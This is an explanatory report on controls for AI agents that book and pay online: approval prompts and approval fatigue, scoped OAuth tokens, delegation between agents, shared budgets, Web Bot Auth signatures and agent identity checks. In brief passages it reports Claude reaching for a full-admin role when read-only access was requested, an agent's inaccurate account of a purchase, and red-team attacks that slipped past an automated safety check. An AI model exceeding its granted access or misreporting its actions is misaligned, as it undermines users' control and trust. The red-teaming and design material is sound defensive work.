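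How a browser enforces approval also matters when someone has to explain a bad purchase. If software outside the model is supposed to hold every payment until the user approves it, an unwanted hotel payment means that someone approved it, the software failed, or the payment took a route the software didn't cover. The provider can investigate each possibility. If the only safeguard was an instruction to the model, the model may not have followed it, and the provider would find it harder to blame the user.

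### How carefully people read prompts

Software can make sure that a prompt appears, but not that the user reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask developers for permission before it runs commands on their computers. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

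An experiment tested attention to approval prompts more directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

Testers also became less attentive as they saw more prompts. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

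Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a mock environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But this comparison was not a controlled experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

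The experiment's findings about coding may not apply to shopping. A developer may see dozens or hundreds of technical prompts a day, while a shopper might see a few a week, in plain language and about their own money, so shoppers could well pay more attention. But their mistakes may also be harder to spot, because a hotel booking for the wrong week looks ordinary, whereas the commands in the experiment were obviously dangerous.

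The earlier estimate of a $14.60 expected loss per booking assumed that the user caught half of the wrong bookings. If the user caught only 13.6%, the expected loss would rise to about $25.23. With no prompt, it would be $29.20.

These results are hard to reconcile with what companies tell users. Google calls monitoring the most important protection when using auto browse, and Anthropic holds users responsible for everything Claude does in their browser.

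### What people choose when they can change the settings

Many developers turn prompts off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

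Yet the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of the requests to run a command. They may find one question about the whole task more worthwhile than a long series of small ones. Users can also reject a plan because they disagree with the approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

Asking the user to approve a plan would not necessarily have prevented the mistake in Lisbon. The user would have been right to approve "Find a refundable room for 14 to 17 May and book it", because the agent made its mistake after the planning stage.

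Some researchers want software to learn what each user would permit. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that learns which data a person is willing to share in different contexts. Another system, Janus, first applies the user's standing rules, then passes requests those rules don't cover to an assistant that can ask the user. This would reduce prompts, but if a booking later goes wrong, a prediction that the user would have agreed is weaker evidence than actual agreement.

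### Asking less often and showing more

One answer to approval fatigue is to ask only about actions that are costly or hard to undo, as ChatGPT's cloud browser is supposed to. Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, safe actions go ahead, and an automated check blocks risky ones while Claude looks for another way. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if Claude can't make progress after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

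Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check with attacks designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

The check in Claude Code might miss a booking for the wrong week, because it looks mainly for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and a hotel booking that the user requested may not look suspicious. But it can also catch actions that don't match the request. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the check stopped it. Comparing the dates a user requested with the dates in a booking is a similar task, provided that the check can see both.

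A prompt can also be more informative. Before ChatGPT shares sensitive information through a site tool, it states what it will share, where the information will go and why. It asks immediately before sending, even if the user has already approved the site or the task. A similar prompt for a booking would show "21 to 24 May, non-refundable, $584", ideally next to the dates and terms the user asked for, because "Book this hotel?" alone gives the user almost no information.

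Taking those terms from the hotel's order data would avoid errors in the agent's own summary. An agent that has misread the calendar may write "14 to 17 May" in its summary, and the user would then approve a booking that doesn't exist. Operator's report of the egg purchase was wrong in a similar way.

The approval should also cover only the order shown. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called SUDP that attaches the user's approval to a standardized description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches this description. If the agent changed the dates after the user approved them, the order would no longer match and the custodian would refuse it.

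A stronger identity check does not solve the same problem. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the wallet's security check uses Face ID, but a face scan can't show that the user read the dates.

Standing rules let the user decide some things in advance. When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership, they planned to let users set spending caps, approval thresholds and limits on merchants, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. An access token can itself contain similar limits.

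Such rules work best when they are narrow. "Always allow actions on this site" is convenient on a news site but riskier on a booking site with a saved card. Anthropic's auto mode ignores users' rules if they are broad enough to let any code run. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, must ask each time it wants to use the browser history, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*. Organizations that use Comet can turn off its "Always Allow" option for their members, according to Perplexity's *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*.

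### The Lisbon booking under three settings

To illustrate how much the settings differ, suppose a user makes 20 hotel bookings a year and the agent takes 30 actions to complete each one. Eight of the rooms cost more than $500, and three are non-refundable.

| Setting | Prompts per year | Prompt for the wrong Lisbon room? | Errors that cause no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every action | 600 | Yes, 30 of them | None |
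| Ask above $500 | 8 | Yes, one | The wrong week in a $480 room |
| Ask if non-refundable | 3 | Yes, one | The wrong week in a refundable room, or a non-refundable rate that the agent took for a refundable one |

All three settings would give the user a chance to catch the error. Asking before every action would give at least two, one when the agent picks 21 May on the calendar and another when it books. But the user would see more than 50 prompts before the end of the year's second booking. In Anthropic's experiment, people who had seen that many in a single session missed about 95% of the dangerous commands.

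The $500 threshold produces a single prompt, which the user is more likely to read. Showing only the price won't help, because the price is within the budget. The prompt has to show the dates or the cancellation terms.

A setting that asks for approval before booking a non-refundable room works best in this case. The user wanted a refundable room, so the prompt would appear only if something had gone wrong. The setting would not catch a refundable room booked for the wrong week, but the user could usually cancel that booking at little cost.

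A user who combined the last two settings would see 8 to 11 prompts a year, depending on how many of the non-refundable rooms also cost more than $500. The agent could still book a refundable $480 room for the wrong week without asking for approval.

A rule to ask whenever the order differs from the request would also catch that room, without prompting for correct bookings. To apply it, software needs the request in a form it can compare with the order, so "14 to 17 May" in a chat message has to be converted into an arrival date and a departure date. If the agent does the conversion and gets the week wrong, the order will match the agent's version of the request, and no prompt will appear.

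## Access tokens that limit what an agent may do

The hotel could make that comparison itself. Its software would need the dates, price limit and cancellation terms that the user approved, in a form it can read and from a trusted source. An access token can hold those terms. The software could then refuse an order that didn't match them, whatever had gone wrong in the agent.

### From consent to booking

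Many online services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one company's software limited access to an account at another company. An agent that books through a hotel's checkout interface could get its access in five steps:

1. The agent sends the user to the hotel's sign-in page, along with a description of the access it wants.
2. The user signs in there, so the agent never sees the password. The hotel shows what the agent has asked for, and the user agrees or refuses.
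3. The hotel's authorization server, the system that issues tokens, sends the agent a one-time code. The agent exchanges the code for a token.
4. The agent attaches the token to each request it sends to the hotel's booking system.
5. The booking system checks who issued the token, whether it has expired and whether it permits the requested action. If any check fails, the system refuses.

The last step happens outside the model, so text planted on a web page can't change what an existing token permits.

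The second step also gives the user a chance to catch a mistake. If the agent asks for permission to book 21 to 24 May, the hotel's consent screen can show those dates. How much the screen shows depends on how detailed the agent's request is.

### Broad and detailed permissions

A traditional scope is a short label such as "book rooms". A token with that scope would let the agent book any room for any week. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that concern about such coarse scopes led to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published as RFC 9396. The extension lets an agent ask for permission in separate fields, which the authorization server can then copy into the token.

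Decoded, a token for the Lisbon booking might look like this (the names and values are invented):

```json
{
  "iss": "hotel-login",
  "aud": "hotel-bookings",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent-17" },
  "exp": 1803910200,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "hash-of-agent-public-key" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "hotel_booking",
    "actions": ["book"],
    "city": "Lisbon",
    "arrival": "2027-05-14",
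    "departure": "2027-05-17",
    "refundable": true,
    "max_total": { "amount": "600.00", "currency": "USD" }
  }]
}
```

The first two fields name the server that issued the token and the system that should accept it. "sub" is the user and "act" is the agent. "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 14:10 UTC on 1 March 2027. "cnf" ties the token to a key the agent holds.

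| What the user wants | Scope "book rooms" | Detailed token |
|---|---|---|
| A room in Lisbon | Can't express it | Can express it |
| 14 to 17 May | Can't express it | Can express it |
| Refundable | Can't express it | Can express it, if user and hotel mean the same thing by "refundable" |
| At most $600 | Can't express it | Can express it, if the hotel's rules say whether the total includes taxes |
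| Only one room | Can't express it | Can express it with an extra field, but the hotel must count the bookings |
| No second room at another hotel | Can't express it | Can't enforce it, because this hotel doesn't see the other booking |
| A room the user will like | Can't express it | Can't express it |

With this token, the hotel would have two reasons to refuse the booking for 21 to 24 May: the dates don't match and the room is non-refundable. This is the first control in the Lisbon case that stops the error without relying on the agent or on the user's attention.

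An access token's limits depend on the hotel to interpret and enforce them. RFC 9396 provides the format but has no standard "hotel_booking" type, so hotels would have to agree on one or each define their own. A hotel might count a room as refundable if the guest can cancel up to 30 days before arrival, while the user expected to have until the day before. The hotel also has mixed incentives to enforce the limits, since refusing an order loses a sale but may avoid a dispute.

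Another drawback of putting a price limit in the token is that the hotel learns this customer will pay up to $600, which it could use to set a higher price. A user who wants to keep the limit private could put it in a restricted payment credential instead.

### Naming the agent and tying the token to its key

RFC 8693, a standard for token exchange, describes how an agent can present one token to an authorization server and receive another that names both the user and the agent. The "act" field identifies the agent, which makes this delegation rather than impersonation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, recommends this approach so that services can log the user and the agent separately.

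The agent's name is only as reliable as the process for registering the agent. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools, has allowed any software to register with a service automatically and obtain credentials. South's OpenID Foundation paper warns that this produces many anonymous agents with no link to a company or developer. A hotel could not rely on the name "travel-agent-17" if nobody had checked who runs the agent.

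Theft is another risk with ordinary tokens, known as bearer tokens. NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

A method called DPoP ties the token to the agent's private key. The authorization server puts a hash of the matching public key in the token's "cnf" field (see above). For each request, the agent signs a short message that includes the address it is contacting and the time. The hotel checks the signature with the public key and confirms that this key matches the hash. A thief who has copied only the token can't produce a valid signature.

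FAPI, a stricter version of OAuth for services such as bank transfers, requires tokens tied to a key in this way or a similar one. But a key doesn't protect against prompt injection. An attacker who manipulates the agent doesn't need to steal its token, because the agent will sign the request.

### Expiry and revocation

A short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen token and from an agent that the user no longer trusts. Suppose the authorization server issues the sample token at 14:00 with a ten-minute lifetime, and the user disconnects the agent at 14:02. A booking system that checks only the signature and expiry time would still accept the agent's orders until 14:10.

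The booking system could close this gap by checking with the authorization server before each order that the token is still valid. This adds a short delay and requires the authorization server to be available. The delay hardly matters for a $584 purchase, but an agent that checks thousands of prices might need a faster method for its searches.

Short-lived access tokens suit a quick booking better than a search that takes days. For longer tasks, OAuth has refresh tokens, which let an agent obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. A refresh token lasts longer, so it is more useful to a thief, and the service must also cancel it when the user disconnects the agent.

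An agent may also need a permission that the user didn't grant at the start. If the only suitable refundable room costs $640 and the agent needs approval while the user is asleep, it could use a protocol called CIBA to send a request to the user's phone, then continue with other work and collect the answer in the morning. The request can include a message explaining what the approval is for.

Because a revocation may arrive late, South's OpenID Foundation paper suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. An agent with a token good for one booking could make at most one bad booking, even if the user's revocation took an hour to reach the hotel. An expiry time doesn't limit the number of bookings, because a fast agent could make many in ten minutes.

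The paper also distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing its identity. An agent whose token has been revoked may still be registered with the service, and an attacker could later exploit that registration. A user who deletes an agent for good would want both the token and the registration removed, but removing them does not cancel a hotel room that the agent has already booked.

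### Proposals for agent credentials

In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed a fuller version of this arrangement with three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, like the tokens people already use to sign in to one site with an account from another. The second describes the agent. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs. It contains the agent's limits, references to the other two tokens (such as their hashes), and an expiry time or a place to check for revocation. A service would verify all three tokens before granting access.

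The agent's token could list what the agent cannot do. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal that treats it as able to do everything a doctor can. The agent can't process video, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records alone and leaves out a specialist's video assessment. If the token listed this limit, the portal could prompt a person to review the video.

They also suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for work and personal tasks, so that a service could reject an attempt to use information from work documents on a personal form. This would help when an agent submits data, because spending limits don't apply there.

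With this design, the company that provides the user's sign-in, such as Google, could see which services the agent visits and build a profile of the user. An agent could instead present verifiable credentials directly to a service, which would avoid some of this tracking and let the agent disclose only the facts that the service needs. South and colleagues acknowledge that sign-in tokens have better-tested support for renewal and revocation, and expect a mixture of the two to be most practical.

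In an October 2025 paper, the OpenID Foundation found that existing OAuth tools suit an agent that works within one organization's systems, or one that connects to a consumer's account while the user is present. They are less suitable for an agent that works across several organizations, as it often would to book a hotel, or that continues long after the user has left.

The paper also warns that companies are building their own incompatible identity systems for agents, and its examples of vendors' systems include products from Microsoft and Okta. If this continues, an agent might need dozens of identities to do its job.

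In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposing a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The draft consists mostly of questions, including how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do, and how an agent can prove its authority to take a specific action.

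The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's description of a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Industry coalitions asked for standards that tie an agent to the person who authorized it. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, they argued that existing bot detection mainly blocks automated visitors and isn't built to recognize legitimate agents.

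NIST has since published general advice, but no detailed design for agents. Its August post warned against sharing passwords with agents and giving them long-lived tokens. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and a second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, while a draft project description is still to come. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity center, and "SI" is the page's term for AI.)

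Consumers will probably have to wait longer. The concept paper focuses on companies, which can see and control their own agents, and leaves individuals' agents for possible later work. The August post says the consumer case is harder, partly because a business has little control over a customer's agent.

### When agents hire other agents

An agent may pass part of its task to another agent. Suppose the user's travel agent asks one sub-agent to search hotel chains and another to search booking sites. Neither should be able to do anything that the travel agent couldn't. If *A*₀ is the set of actions the user allowed, and *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the sets that successive agents in a chain receive, then:

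*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂ ⊇ …

An agent can pass on only permissions it has, so authority can shrink or stay the same at each step but never grow. Researchers call this narrowing "attenuation". If the user allows a travel agent to book a refundable room in Lisbon, the agent can let a sub-agent search for such rooms without letting it book one, but it can't let the sub-agent book a room in Porto.

One way to enforce this is to have the travel agent exchange its token for a narrower one at the authorization server. The server can refuse any request that would widen the permissions, and it has a record of every token in case the user wants to revoke them. This method requires an extra exchange at every step.

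Token formats such as Macaroons let an agent narrow a token by itself. The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and computes a code from the token's identifier. Whoever adds a restriction then uses the existing code as the key for the next one:

*c*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*c*₁ = HMAC(*c*₀, "city = Lisbon")

*c*₂ = HMAC(*c*₁, "search only")

HMAC is a hash function that also takes a key. The sub-agent receives the restrictions and *c*₂, but not *c*₁. It can add a restriction by computing *c*₃, but it can't remove "search only", because it can't work backwards from *c*₂ to *c*₁. The issuer knows *K*, so it can repeat the calculation and check the result.

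Revocation is harder with these tokens because the issuer may not know that the narrower versions exist. If the user disconnects the travel agent, there is no obvious way to tell every service that the sub-agents should lose access too.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that fixed tokens are a poor basis for delegation chains because their contents stay the same when circumstances change. In their framework, the service keeps a graph of who has delegated what to whom and checks it on each request. For example, an employee could let an email agent read her mailbox only while it runs inside the company's network. If the agent moved outside, the next check would fail without anyone having to replace a token. This approach suits a company that controls the graph better than it suits a traveler dealing with unrelated hotels.

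Even with a graph, someone has to decide what revoking access means. In VERA, a system described by Zhou and Zhang, a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of permission to it remains valid. If the user had authorized the hotel sub-agent both directly and through the travel agent, the sub-agent would keep running after the user disconnected the travel agent. This is logical but may surprise a user who thought they had switched everything off.

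### Two agents and one $600 budget

Attenuation doesn't stop sub-agents from together exceeding a shared budget. The travel agent has permission to spend $600, and it gives each of its two sub-agents a token with a $600 limit. Neither limit is higher than the original, so both tokens pass the test. But if each sub-agent books a $600 room, the user pays $1,200.

The travel agent could split the money and give each sub-agent $300, but then neither could book the $584 room. Instead, it could keep one balance that both sub-agents must check before buying. This works only if the check and the deduction happen as a single step. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) points out that two simultaneous requests can both read the same balance and together exceed the limit.

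Suppose one sub-agent finds a room for $584 just as the other finds one for $590:

| Event | Check now, deduct after booking | Reserve the money first |
|---|---|---|
| First sub-agent asks for $584 | Sees $600 and goes ahead | Reserves $584, leaving $16 |
| Second sub-agent asks for $590 | Also sees $600 and goes ahead | Sees $16 and has to stop |
| Total spent | $1,174 | $584 |

Blackburn and colleagues work for ChainIT, which sells authorization systems, and their paper describes the company's own design. The system reserves the money before it issues a credential, which is valid for one exact transaction. Bounded Agents, a research system that Zhou and Zhang describe, also tracks budgets across a session. Its guarantees likewise assume that it decides on requests one at a time.

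Budget reservations need rules for failed purchases. If a hotel's server stops responding after the first sub-agent sends its order, the travel agent may be unable to determine whether the booking went through. Releasing the reserved $584 could let the second sub-agent buy another room, while holding it could leave the user with no room. The safest course is to hold the money until the hotel confirms whether the room was booked.

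Someone also has to track how much of the $600 has been spent. Two unrelated hotels have no reason to share that record, so each would see only a valid $600 token. The agent provider could track the spending, or the card issuer could enforce the limit if both sub-agents had to pay with the same restricted payment token. If two bookings went through anyway, the hotels would have done nothing wrong, and any scrutiny would fall on whoever issued the full allowance twice.

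### From ordinary language to rules

All of these checks enforce the rule in the token, which may not match what the user meant. For example, a user who asks for a room at "about $600" hasn't said whether the token should permit $620. If the model sets the limit at $600, it may miss the best room, but if it sets the limit at $650, it may spend more than the user wanted.

South and colleagues propose that a model translate the user's request into an access rule, which the user then corrects or approves. In their example, a user lets an agent work on files about "projectAlpha" but not on financial folders, and the model writes a rule that allows the project's files and blocks a folder called "financials2023".

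In the same example, a rule that blocks only that folder by name won't cover one called "financials2024" that a colleague creates later, a problem South and colleagues call contextual drift. They also warn that users may miss subtle errors in translation, especially when the rules are long, and that a prompt injection could cause the model to write a rule broader than the user intended.

Some systems try to reduce these risks. Conseca, which Zhou and Zhang describe, derives its rules only from information marked in advance as trustworthy, so a hotel's web page should not influence them. Other systems choose a token's scopes by how closely their meaning matches the task. A model can still choose the wrong limit, which the cryptography will then protect.

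The OpenID Foundation paper is more optimistic, arguing that precise rules keep an agent within bounds even if it misinterprets the user. That is true if the rule is right and the agent makes its mistake afterwards. But if the agent puts the wrong week into the token, the rule will allow the wrong booking unless the user notices the error on the consent screen. At least for a hotel booking, it would often be safer for the user to fill in a short form with two date fields and a price than for the agent to translate the request into a rule.

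### Agents that never ask for a token

An AI browser can bypass the limits in access tokens by using the user's signed-in session. When a user signs in to a hotel's website, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. If an agent clicks "Book" in that browser, the request includes the same cookie as it would if the user had clicked. The website doesn't require an access token, so it has no permitted dates or price limit to check.

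According to South's OpenID Foundation paper, such agents bypass the controls built for software interfaces. Even excellent token checks at a hotel would protect only the customers whose agents used its software interface for checkout.

Users have little reason to prefer that route if it means an extra sign-in and consent screen at every hotel, while an AI browser is already logged in. NIST acknowledges in its August post that people will keep sharing their logins unless the secure method is also easy. The post mentions early work by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, on credentials that would tie an agent to its user. Until such credentials are common, a hotel that wants agents to use tokens must first find out which of its website visitors are agents.

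## How a website can verify an agent and the person behind it

The hotel needs to know more than whether a visitor is an agent. For the Lisbon booking, it may want to know four separate things.

| What the hotel may want to know | How it would help with the booking | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the visitor an agent? | The hotel could ask it to confirm the dates or send it to the checkout interface | A label the agent sends, or patterns in its behavior |
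| Which provider runs it? | The hotel would know which company to contact about a fault | A signature made with the provider's key |
| Which instance is acting? | The provider could find its records of this booking | An identifier for the session |
| Which person does it serve? | The hotel could charge the right customer and expect the right guest | A sign-in or an identity credential |

An instance is one running copy of an agent, such as the one working on the Lisbon trip. The same provider may be running a million others.

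A hotel might be certain that a request came from ChatGPT but not know whose trip it is. If the agent uses the customer's own login, the hotel knows the account but not that an agent is using it. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, points out that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", so telling people from bots doesn't solve a site's problems.

### Labels and network addresses

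Every browser sends websites a user-agent string, a short label with its name and version. Any program can copy this label, so a price scraper can identify itself as ChatGPT, or an agent as Chrome. Agents sometimes do this for innocent reasons. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes an agent that runs on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and uses Chromium's label so that pages display properly.

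Sites also look at network addresses. A provider can publish a list of the addresses its agents use, but it often rents its computers from a cloud company that has many other customers and moves addresses between them. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) says a list of approved addresses is out of date within a week. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is slow and expensive. An agent on the user's own laptop has the user's home address, which reveals nothing about the agent.

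A provider could also agree on a password with each website. That might work for a few large partners, but not for an agent that may visit the website of any hotel in Lisbon.

### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Web Bot Auth replaces the label with a digital signature that any site can check without a prior arrangement. It builds on RFC 9421, a 2024 standard for signing HTTP requests, the messages that browsers and agents send to websites. Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted it as a working group document on 1 September 2026. It is still a draft, though several companies already use it.

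Suppose the provider's domain is agent.example and its agent is placing the Lisbon order. The request might look like this, with invented and shortened values:

```http
POST /bookings HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:hash-of-the-order:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
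    created=1803909600;expires=1803909660;
    keyid="hash-of-public-key";nonce="k7Qz41";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:signature-value:
```

1. The provider creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. The agent prepares the order and lists the parts of the request that its signature will cover. Here these are the type of request, the hotel's domain, the page, a hash of the order and the provider's address.
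3. The agent signs those parts, together with the start and end times and the one-time value ("nonce"), and adds the signature to the request.
4. The hotel reads the provider's address from the "Signature-Agent" line and fetches the public key from there, unless it has a recent copy.
5. The hotel checks the signature. If anyone has changed a covered part since the agent signed it, the check fails.
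6. The hotel checks the time limit. This signature is good for one minute, from 14:00 to 14:01 UTC on 1 March 2027.
7. If the hotel uses one-time values, it confirms that it hasn't seen this one before and records it.

Leaving out some technical fields, and with ‖ meaning "joined to", the signature is:

*s* = Sign(private key, method ‖ domain ‖ page ‖ H(order) ‖ provider ‖ times ‖ nonce)

The draft requires a time limit but lets the parties decide whether to use a one-time value. Without a one-time value, someone who copies a signed request can resend it until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check for repeated values. A hotel that does check has to look up and record the value in a single step, or two copies that arrive together could both pass.

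The draft requires the signature to cover only the site's domain and the provider's address. Someone who copied a signature that covers only these could attach it to a different order at the same hotel. Covering the order itself is optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, but it is well worth doing for a purchase. If the hotel keeps a signed order for 21 to 24 May, along with the public key, the provider can't plausibly claim that the hotel changed the dates.

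Sometimes the hotel can't get the key, perhaps because the provider's server is down. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as unverified rather than as one with a bad signature. They also warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature, since most requests on the web have none.

If a key is stolen, the provider can remove it from its published list, but a site with a saved copy of the list will accept the key until that copy expires. The sample list in the draft allows sites to keep a copy for a day, and the draft includes no quicker way to cancel a key.

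### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at agent.example signed the request. As Meunier and Major acknowledge, it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. A fraudster can buy a domain and publish a key there, and the agent that books the wrong week in Lisbon would still pass all seven steps.

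This is the usual first objection to the scheme, and its designers concede it. They reply that a site needs a stable name before it can judge conduct. If agent.example keeps making bookings that guests dispute, the hotel can limit or block it without affecting whoever rents the same network address next month. A bad provider can abandon its domain and start again under a new one, but it then has no reputation. How much of a disadvantage that is depends on how sites treat newcomers.

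### What the payment networks add

A small hotel has little chance of building up its own record on hundreds of agent providers. Visa and Mastercard offer to vet them.

Cloudflare (2025) announced in October 2025 that it and Visa had developed the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets payment networks integrate Web Bot Auth. Mastercard's Agent Pay also uses Web Bot Auth. Under both, a provider registers with the network before its agents can pay. The hotel can then check whether Visa or Mastercard has approved the agent instead of deciding for itself whether to trust agent.example.

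In Visa's protocol, the signature also shows whether the agent is browsing or intends to pay, and it must include a one-time value. The agent can attach signed details that help a merchant recognize an existing customer, along with payment information. Agent Pay links the registered agent to a payment token, so the card payment can show that an agent was involved.

### Know Your Agent

Banks have to verify their customers' identities under rules known as "know your customer". Payment companies have borrowed the phrase. On 10 September 2026, Ant International (2026), a digital payments company, announced with Mastercard and Visa that the three had begun work on a shared "Know Your Agent" framework. It has three parts:

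- **Traceability.** Each agent is to have a link to a validated operator, cardholder or business.
- **Certification.** The companies would assess each agent against shared security and behavior requirements.
- **Monitoring.** They would keep evaluating the agent, using signals about its identity and its transactions.

These are aims so far. The announcement contains no specification, so a provider can't yet look up which tests its agent would have to pass or how many bad purchases would make it lose the certificate.

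The published traceability requirement also uses the word "or", so a link to either the operator or the cardholder would satisfy it. The difference matters because the hotel would learn which company to call from an operator link and whose trip it is from a cardholder link.

Ant's chief innovation officer, Jiang-Ming Yang, told CNBC that an agent registered with Ant would not need to register again with Visa or Mastercard, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. But the companies' joint announcement says that each network will keep its own verification and decision processes, so one of the networks might still refuse payments from an agent registered with Ant.

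Meanwhile, the card networks are moving ahead separately. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that in September Visa and Mastercard both released products for managing the risks of agents. In November, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reported on pilots by Visa, the business payment companies BILL and Billtrust, and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys unit.

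Monitoring seems the most likely of the three parts to reduce mistakes like the Lisbon one. A single booking for the wrong week looks normal, but a network with records of thousands of an agent's purchases could detect that the agent's users dispute hotel bookings unusually often.

### Identifiers for a single agent

A provider's signature is the same for all its users. If one ChatGPT user tests stolen cards on the hotel's website, the hotel might have to choose between tolerating the abuse and blocking everyone who uses ChatGPT, including honest customers.

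*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. The paper compares this to an aircraft identifier, which picks out one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other aircraft of the same type. Anyone dealing with the instance could look up the information attached to its identifier.

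"IDs for AI Systems" proposes identifiers because people can now lack information they need about a system. A user may be unable to check whether it has a certain safety certificate, an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and it may be unclear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. According to the paper, identifiers seem most worthwhile where AI systems can have large effects, such as when they make financial transactions or contact real people.

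In the Lisbon case, the hotel could give the provider the instance's identifier. The provider could then find the session and check whether the user typed the wrong week or the agent misread the right one. Without the identifier, the provider would have to search for a booking of about the right price at about the right time. The identifier would be useless, though, if the provider had already deleted the session, for example after a week.

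IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) is a draft format for a file in which an agent states its identity, purpose and keys, and how many requests to expect from it. The file describes the agent in general, so it would cover the certificate better than the investigation.

*Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (Cloudflare, 5 November 2026) argues that a user's relationship with a website should survive the use of an agent. Cloudflare now offers sites a "Hashed User ID", which lets them act against one account behind a shared agent without shutting out the others, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). The ID identifies a customer of the agent provider, who may be running several agents, but does not give the site the customer's name.

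### Verifying the person

Web Bot Auth deliberately leaves out the human user. To find out who the customer is, the hotel needs a separate check.

A passkey is the strongest common way to sign in. When the user creates an account, their phone or computer makes a pair of keys for that website and gives the site the public key. At each sign-in, the site sends a random number, the user unlocks the device with a face, fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the number. The site then checks the signature with the public key. The device won't use the key on any other domain, so a fake hotel site can't collect anything it could use on the real one.

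An agent in a remote browser can't sign in with the user's passkey alone, because the key is on the user's device or in their password manager. The hotel therefore gets good evidence that someone able to unlock the passkey was present at sign-in. But the agent can then act in the signed-in session for hours while the user is asleep. To get evidence about the booking itself, the hotel could ask for the passkey again just before payment and show the dates on the same screen.

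A passkey shows that this is the same customer who opened the account, but it doesn't prove their legal name, since they may have typed in any name. To verify a name or an age, the site needs an identity credential, such as a digital driving license. The issuer signs facts about the holder, and the holder's device presents these facts along with proof that the credential belongs to that device. Some formats let the holder prove they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth.

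Most shops don't need to know that much. The credential is more useful for submitting data. In the earlier example of an insurance application with the wrong date of birth, the insurer could take the date from a government-signed credential, so the agent couldn't mistype it.

The hotel must also connect the person to the agent. A thief could sign up for a respectable agent and use it with a customer's stolen session cookie. The agent's signature and the customer's account would both be valid, even though the customer had never used that agent. The delegation token that South and colleagues proposed makes the connection by having the user sign a statement that refers to both identities.

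### How many agents identify themselves

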